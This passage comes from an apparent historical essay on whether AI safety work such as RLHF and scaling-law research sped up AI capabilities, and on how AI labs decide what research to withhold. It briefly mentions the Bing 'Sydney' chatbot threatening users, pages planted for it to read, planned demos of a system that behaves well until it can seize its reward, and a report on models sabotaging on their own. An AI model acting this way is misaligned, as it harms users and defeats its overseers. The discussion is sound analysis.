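In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He also guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

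He expected a small number because safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to accelerate it. A participant in another LessWrong thread, *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, put spending at $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on capabilities. If a dollar spent on safety advanced capabilities as much as a dollar spent on capabilities, safety research would speed up the field by one part in 2,000, or about two days in ten years. Someone who replied was not reassured, because they thought most alignment researchers had no credible plan for preventing their insights from helping capabilities research. The average is also of little use if a few safety researchers happened to be working on whatever was holding the companies back.

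Christiano's main critic in the comments believed this had happened. The critic had spent two years telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial success, and ChatGPT seemed to prove it. In the critic's view, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. The critic also believed that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was like adding $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities.

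Christiano thought the figure absurd at first, and the critic tried to justify it:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 might be $200 billion to $500 billion.
- It might vary from one year to another by about half.
- About half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, might depend on how well particular products did.
- ChatGPT would then have to account for between 8 and 20 percent of that amount, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product yet.

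The critic was counting far more kinds of spending as investment than Christiano had realised. On that definition, Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion. He also offered a correction in the critic's favour, noting that when many independent causes act together, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred such causes worth $10 billion each could account for the variation, since the square root of 100 × 10² is 100. An effect of $10 billion is therefore less extraordinary than it sounds.

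Christiano and the critic still disagreed about how much sooner AGI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had simply not released it, AGI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards AGI than other AI spending, and that there was some chance of a much worse race. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, the critic raised the estimate of its impact by half.

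Both ranges are for ChatGPT as a whole. The critic gave RLHF at least half the credit, which implies four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect, so he considered RLHF's share small. Either figure is far smaller than the ten years Soares was willing to give up for better foundations. But RLHF is only one project, and the weeks from several such projects would add up.

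### Was RLHF what made ChatGPT succeed?

Both could appeal to some evidence, because OpenAI had released models trained in different ways. Text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating answers that human reviewers rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, came out a few days before ChatGPT and was trained using RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He gave more weight to ChatGPT's free and convenient website, and to the fact that the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

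Users in the thread reported different experiences. One had found conversations with the older model unimpressive, then noticed on the day of ChatGPT's release that it was much better. Another found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying. These are only a few reports, and a more serious problem is that the older model had also learned from human ratings. Comparing the two models therefore shows the value of one way of using human feedback over another. OpenAI may also have trained them on different data.

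A few weeks later Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became known as Sydney and was soon insulting and threatening its users. The critic, relying on guesses by the writer Gwern, believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF. If so, that method had produced a chatbot no company could sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find.

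Sydney is weak evidence, but one suggestion from this part of the discussion seems right. RLHF may do little to improve a typical answer and much more to prevent terrible ones. Tests of average accuracy would barely detect that difference, but it would matter a great deal to a large company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot. If so, RLHF sped up AI because it worked as a safety measure, at least in the modest sense of stopping a chatbot from abusing people.

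The remaining question is whether somebody else would soon have done it. The critic said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (it was actually about two and a half years), and that the only other laboratory to build its own version was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done this or something equally good without him. The critic replied that Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have held back if someone had made the case to him. It seems doubtful that a conversation would have been enough. But for two years or more, hardly anyone outside a small circle of safety researchers and their colleagues seems to have tried the method, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view that it was bound to come when it was needed.

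He also suspected that the number of people entering the field mattered more than the date of AGI, while the critic worried most about the number of companies. The critic thought a race between Google and Microsoft would make AI much harder to regulate. Another participant disagreed, because big companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and because a frightened public might demand regulation. Public opinion did shift. In its own history, MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT with starting a much wider discussion of extinction. ChatGPT may have brought AGI a month or two closer, but that discussion also gave MIRI an audience for its campaign to stop it.

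### Scaling up for the sake of safety

Christiano thought his critics were wrong to focus on RLHF. In his view, the main argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training large language models.

Anthropic's co-founders have spoken openly about the link between safety research and scaling. In a conversation Anthropic published, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models had not been smart enough for it to work. Another co-founder recalled that the scaling work was done within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team wanted to forecast AI trends so that other people would take AI and safety seriously.

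The forecasts became what researchers call scaling laws. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says that several of the company's future founders showed in 2019 that AI systems improve predictably as developers increase their size and the amount of training data. Partly because of these results, the same team led the effort to train GPT-3, a network with over 173 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Companies have a much stronger reason to spend money on larger systems when they can predict the improvement.

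Two of the early worries fit this episode fairly well. The first was Dai's slippery slope from safe problems to dangerous ones. Safety researchers at OpenAI went from human preferences to a method for learning them, and then to the larger models that the method needed. The second was MIRI's nervousness about forecasts, which looks less eccentric after this episode. A scaling law differs from the estimate of AGI's arrival that people discouraged Jessica Taylor from publishing, because readers can also learn from it what to build. But OpenAI's safety team did set out to forecast AI, and its forecasts helped to justify a far larger model.

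None of this shows how much later GPT-3 would have come without them. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group had believed in scaling more strongly than most people at OpenAI, and had been among the first to do so. If he is right, their work probably made a real difference to the date. But people who adopt an idea early tend to underestimate how many others shared it, and other researchers could have found the same trend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also believed in large models.

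It is also debatable whether the work on scaling was safety research. It was if research is classified by motive, in which case safety research contributed directly to the most important advance in AI of its time, but by content it was capabilities research by people who were worried about safety. The concern about acceleration also covered what safety researchers would go on to do, however their work was classified. Dai asked in 2013 what would happen once a field existed and its members followed their interests, and some members of the field that formed trained GPT-3.

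Research meant only to demonstrate a danger can run into the same difficulty. Christiano wanted to build small, contained examples of the failures he feared, such as a system that behaves well until it sees a chance to seize its reward. A commenter objected that the most informative examples would have to share the abilities of a truly dangerous system, so building them would advance capabilities.

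### When safety scores track capability

The two kinds of research are also hard to separate in the tests that researchers use to measure progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and looked for the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capabilities score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

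They then ranked the same models on tests that researchers present as measures of safety, and calculated how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent would mean full agreement, and zero would mean no relationship. A negative figure would mean that more capable models were less safe. Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40 percent as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

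| Test of alignment with human preferences | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation used in training |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In MT-Bench, a language model grades 80 conversations in a way meant to match human preferences. Some of the best models without chat training scored higher on MT-Bench than many models with it. These results suggest that a company could improve its "alignment" scores by training a larger model and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

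These correlations are not direct evidence for the acceleration concern. They compare finished models and suggest that greater capability raises safety scores, whereas Dai and others feared that work on safety would raise capability. They also describe models from 2024 and earlier. But they do undermine the hope that researchers can follow differential intellectual progress by choosing topics that sound like safety. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, and thought that plausible arguments about the distinction between safety and capability had often misled people. They recommended that anyone who designs a safety test report how closely it tracks capability, but warned that even a low correlation does not make a test good.

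Researchers could test this more directly by measuring a model's abilities before and after applying a safety method to it. That would help with shared foundations, where the question is whether the method itself makes AI more capable. It would not have settled the argument between Christiano and his critic, because a test of the model's abilities would have missed the most likely effect. If RLHF brought AGI closer, it probably did so mostly by turning an existing model into a product that a hundred million people wanted to use.

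## Do later disclosure policies rest on the same reasoning?

Several AI companies also withhold some of their research, and a few give reasons much like the Singularity Institute's. But companies have other reasons for secrecy, such as beating rivals and preventing misuse of their products.

### Openness about what?

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others. At the time most leading developers were fairly open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI, then about a year old, had put openness in its name. Bostrom judged each form of openness separately:

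- **Safety techniques:** openness is "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things.
- **Science and source code:** openness spreads useful technology in the short run, but may make the last stage of the race to advanced AI closer.
- **Capabilities:** telling people what AI can do, and how fast it is likely to improve, helps society prepare but may encourage competitors.
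- **Goals and plans:** openness is generally welcome, since rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners on safety.

The acceleration concern amounts to doubting that safety research can meet the condition attached to the first of these. If a theory of safe AI contains most of a theory of AGI, publishing it also reveals much of how to build AGI.

Bostrom gave little weight to acceleration itself. He expected a small increase in openness to speed up progress only modestly, and he saw some advantages in faster progress. People alive today would be more likely to live long enough to benefit, and a superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes.

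He was more worried that publication would shrink the leading project's lead over its rivals. If everybody has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data, so more projects will be close to the front. He imagined a project that needs six months to make its AI safe after everything else is finished. With an eight-month lead, it can do that work and still finish two months before anybody else. If publication has cut its lead to two months, a less careful rival will finish four months before it does. Publication can do this damage even if it doesn't make the first AGI arrive sooner.

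A race with many projects is also harder to slow by agreement. If each project independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27 percent with three projects and 88 percent with twenty.

Bostrom's argument resembles MIRI's explanation in 2013 that it withheld research to give Friendly AI projects a long-term advantage, but his applies to whichever project is in front. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety work, so the eight months would not help if a company used them to improve a product.

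Bostrom also saw a drawback to secrecy. Developers get more feedback about whether an AI works than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety, and outsiders may correct them. He allowed an exception for an unusually altruistic and safety-minded group, because careless outsiders might dilute its efforts. The Singularity Institute and many other groups would presumably have claimed this exception.

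Like Nesov in 2012, he considered having a project share its early work openly and keep its later work secret. Early results would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing them might do little harm. But a project that can stop sharing whenever it likes can't use its openness to convince rivals that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

### Telling the motives apart

A developer might withhold research to avoid speeding up AGI, to prevent misuse, or to protect a commercial advantage. These motives often lead to the same decision, but not always. A faster way to train neural networks would help both AGI builders and commercial rivals, but a fraudster could do little with it. A trick for getting a chatbot to explain how to make a virus could be dangerously misused, but it wouldn't speed up AGI. A test showing that a competitor's model is safer could hurt the developer's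 sales, but it wouldn't speed up AGI or enable misuse.

A company that hides its methods to protect its sales will still sell the product, but one that is worried about acceleration has a reason to delay the product too. ChatGPT attracted money and competitors to AI even though OpenAI revealed few details of how it built the system.

### Withholding a model but publishing the method

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its AI research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this publishing in the future, but to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. This is close to the distinction Bostrom drew the year before. But "safety and security" could refer to acceleration, misuse or both. OpenAI also said in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which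 is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of acceleration.

The first prominent test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI said it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released two larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

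OpenAI had withheld the training code and data as well as the model, but it published a paper on the method at the start. The paper described how a larger network trained on varied text could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. A spammer needs a finished model, but somebody trying to build AGI can learn more from the paper, so the Singularity Institute would have had more reason to hide the paper than the model. The staged release therefore rested on a different fear, that of misuse, although both organisations believed that delay would give people time to prepare.

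OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, but Altman had published a new set of principles that April. Index.vn counted twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new document. It is presented as an extension of OpenAI's strategy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing successively more capable systems so that society can adjust to each. This strategy is almost the opposite of what the acceleration concern recommends, because each release may also attract investment and competitors.

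The new principles do allow restrictions. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* quotes a line about having to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and interprets it as reserving the right to limit access to models. According to a blog post, *From “Benefit Humanity” to “Trade Off Empowerment”* (2026), Altman also dropped the Charter's promise to stop competing if another laboratory got closer to AGI. The promise applied to projects that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously, and it offered a way to ease the race without secrecy. Because both documents are online, it is unclear whether the promise still holds.

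The fear of misuse also dominates the current debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. In July 2026 dozens of companies signed a letter urging the American government not to restrict them. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with parts of the letter. In a statement published by Anthropic, he worried that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. He wanted rigorous testing before release, but denied advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category.

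Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that such companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. That is a reason to check Amodei's claim about biology, but it doesn't make the claim false. A company's business also doesn't reliably predict its position. OpenAI sells closed models too and, according to the same article, was also warning politicians about powerful open ones. Yet Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), published five days later, lists OpenAI among the companies behind the letter.

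### Secrecy to avoid acceleration

Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety, reasoned much more like the Singularity Institute. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applied only to information that might speed up AGI, and explicitly excluded information that was merely bad for the company's reputation. Conjecture was sure that some employees would come across ways to make AI more capable while looking for ways to make it safe.

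The policy gave five examples of information to treat as dangerous. Three were code, techniques and theories that would let people train networks faster. The other two were the fact that Conjecture was using a published technique for this purpose and the fact that it was interested in doing so. Neither fact would teach anyone a new method, but a rival might learn from either which published method was worth trying, so both are attention hazards in Bostrom's sense.

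Conjecture classed every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only members of chosen groups could know about a private one. Anybody could ask to make a new project secret. The company's infohazard coordinator, its chief executive Connor Leahy, would normally agree and had to justify a refusal. Everyone working on a private project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree before it could be made public.

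The policy also quantified Dai's worry about leaks. If each of thirty people independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping every secret, the probability that all thirty do so is 0.95^30, or 21 percent. With a 99 percent chance each, the probability is still only 74 percent. Conjecture concluded that a secret shared with the whole company would get out.

Some of the rules address problems like those Jessica Taylor had described at MIRI the year before, although Conjecture did not mention her. Employees could say that they were working on a secret project, but nothing more about it. If anyone asked, they were supposed to admit that a policy prevented them from discussing some things, though the accompanying advice recommended that they usually avoid implying that such secrets existed. Conjecture expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on employees, particularly those whose friends were mostly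 colleagues. It considered ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects, and two employees volunteered as confidants.

One reader objected that Leahy would be the only person who knew every secret, so he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Another noticed that every member of a project could block its move from secret to private, so secrecy would become harder to relax as more people learned the secret. The policy also gave much more detail on who should decide than on how to recognise a dangerous idea. Muehlhauser's list of safe problems had the same gap ten years earlier. Conjecture still had the policy on its website in August 2026, though its staff may no longer follow it.

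Anthropic gave the same reason for secrecy on a much larger scale. In March 2023, it said that it generally did not publish research on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also wanted to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities. It had trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it first for safety research and began to release Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

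That delay is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than its refusal to publish. Any company might keep its training methods from competitors, but it would not normally hold back a product that was ahead of theirs.

Anthropic treats its other research as safety work, including new ways of training AI to behave well and attempts to understand what happens inside a network. It counts RLHF as safety research, so the method that Christiano's critic blamed for ChatGPT falls on the publishable side. A LessWrong reader raised this problem and added an example from research into networks' inner workings. Researchers at Stanford had just designed Hyena, an alternative to the transformer that could handle longer texts with less computation. They had said that their work would have been impossible without progress in that field, and had cited several of Anthropic's results.

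This is an unusually clear case of safety research supplying foundations for capabilities research, because the builders said so. It is less clear how much difference the safety research made, because researchers are often generous in their acknowledgements and the companies kept using transformers.

An Anthropic employee replied that the company considered no area of research entirely safe to publish. It weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and had a formal review for difficult cases. The employee thought it would be irresponsible to explain in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe. Anthropic appears to decide case by case, as the Singularity Institute did, but with a more formal procedure.

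Anthropic has also accepted some risk of acceleration, in a trade similar to Soares's. It argued that some dangers and safety methods appear only in large models, so safety researchers need access to the most advanced ones. It wanted to avoid hastening dangerous technology through safety research without limiting careful researchers to systems far behind everyone else's.

Anthropic's 2023 statement was still online in July 2026, on a page that also advertised the new Claude Opus 5 as "a step change improvement" on its predecessors. The company can keep its methods private and still speed up AI if its products lead other companies to spend more.

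### Protecting a competitive edge

Google DeepMind's restrictions seem to have had a more ordinary, commercial purpose. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The laboratory introduced several layers of approval and a six-month embargo on some papers to maintain its competitive edge, according to a summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). El Balad, an Egyptian news site, adds that the embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI.

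Google had a good commercial reason to regret publishing the transformer, because OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. Someone worried about acceleration might regret that publication even more, and welcome the embargo whatever Google's motives were. Six months is a long time when companies are competing to release products, but it is a small part of the ten to forty years that the institute's staff were thinking about in 2013.

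The motive for withholding a paper matters more when the paper contains bad news. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who say DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. El Balad's version mentions a paper suggesting that Google's Gemini was less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another about security flaws in ChatGPT. The worry about speeding up AGI gives no reason to hide a safety comparison, which is the kind of information Bostrom wanted outsiders to have. There could be a good reason to delay the paper on security flaws. A person close to DeepMind said that it did not block such research, but gave companies a chance to fix flaws before anyone published them.

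These accounts come from anonymous staff rather than a published policy, and later events do not show that Google has relaxed the rules. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* describes this as part of a change in research strategy. In September Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, with DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg as managing editor. Its first publications cover subjects such as economic policy and the transparency of AI reasoning, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, DeepMind Launch Institute To Examine Artificial General Intelligence, Says Report*. An organisation can publish more on policy while publishing less about its methods, as OpenAI predicted in its Charter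 that it would do.

### Who decides, and who can check?

The table compares these policies with the Singularity Institute's. The last column covers checks on research secrecy, which are rarer than checks on whether a model is safe to release.

| Organisation | What it withholds | Main reason given or reported | Who decides | Outside check on research secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, up to 2013 | Some results and open problems | Danger, and a lead for Friendly AI | Yudkowsky and a few staff | None known |
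| OpenAI, from 2018 | Some research, and at first the full GPT-2 | Safety, security and misuse | The company | None known |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Anything likely to speed up AGI | Acceleration | Project members and the coordinator | Trusted outsiders, before publication |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Most capabilities research | Acceleration | The company, with formal review of hard cases | None known |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Some papers, for six months or longer | Competitive advantage | Several approvers inside the company | None known |

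Conjecture's policy let outsiders stop the company from publishing too much, but gave nobody outside a way to object that it was publishing too little. Outsiders had no say over secret projects.

OpenAI has more elaborate arrangements for its models. Its summary of its safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025) describes an internal advisory group that makes recommendations to its leaders, and a board committee that can delay a major release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt releases. Even if the committee uses this power well, outsiders cannot learn from that whether OpenAI has good reasons for withholding a paper.

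The outside review that Anthropic obtained in 2025 also checked the company's judgement of its models, not its judgement of which discoveries to keep quiet. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote an independent review, which Anthropic published with the report.

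A LessWrong commenter suggested a way to check the second kind of judgement too. A company could show its infohazard policy to an outside auditor, who would publish an opinion on it without revealing the details. MIRI's donors could have used a similar audit after 2018, when they were paying for work they couldn't read.

Employees are another possible check, but their contracts may limit what they say. 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet, cites a Washington Post report that DeepMind staff in London felt unable to voice concerns about AI because of a non-disparagement clause, though they weren't sure whether Google could or would enforce it. Such a clause can keep employees from raising safety concerns even if they don't intend to reveal technical secrets.

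Recent transparency laws require companies to disclose some of this safety information. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. They do not have to publish their research insights, and they can withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger the public.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company tried to stop people from using its models to make weapons. The public version omits proprietary information, material that might help attackers, and some unfinished analysis. The list of omissions does not mention material that might speed up AGI development. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate sections on redactions and external review of its risk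 reports.

A company could therefore obey a transparency law and still hide every discovery that would speed up AGI. Transparency and secrecy might conflict if a new safety measure were also a better way to build AI, because an honest explanation of why a model was safe might then reveal the discovery.

### Influence or resemblance?

The best evidence that people from the institute influenced a later policy comes from Conjecture. It thanked Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kosoy and Evan Hubinger, all of whom had worked with MIRI, for feedback on its rules. It also named Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger as possible outside advisers, though they had not yet confirmed. This shows that they helped shape the policy, but not that Conjecture got the basic idea from them.

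Bostrom thanked Muehlhauser and Bensinger for their comments, and especially Carl Shulman, who had helped with several parts of the manuscript. Shulman had defended the institute's decision theory research against Dai, so at least one participant in that argument helped with the later analysis. Bostrom also thanked Legg and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. They had therefore encountered the case against some forms of openness years before their laboratory restricted publication, but the reports from 2025 attribute the restrictions to competition.

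The evidence shows only that the reasoning behind OpenAI's publication policy resembles the early worries about Friendly AI research. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a role in the decision to start the company, but that isn't evidence of where its publication policy came from.

Anthropic has closer personal links to MIRI. Amodei and Karnofsky both took part in MIRI's 2013 conversation about whether to work in public. Karnofsky later helped write Anthropic's sabotage report, and Hubinger reviewed it. Such conversations may plausibly have affected what Anthropic publishes, but Anthropic did not credit MIRI in its 2023 statement, so this too counts only as a resemblance.

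People can arrive at this kind of policy independently. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged other physicists to withhold their research on nuclear chain reactions because he feared it would help Germany build a bomb.
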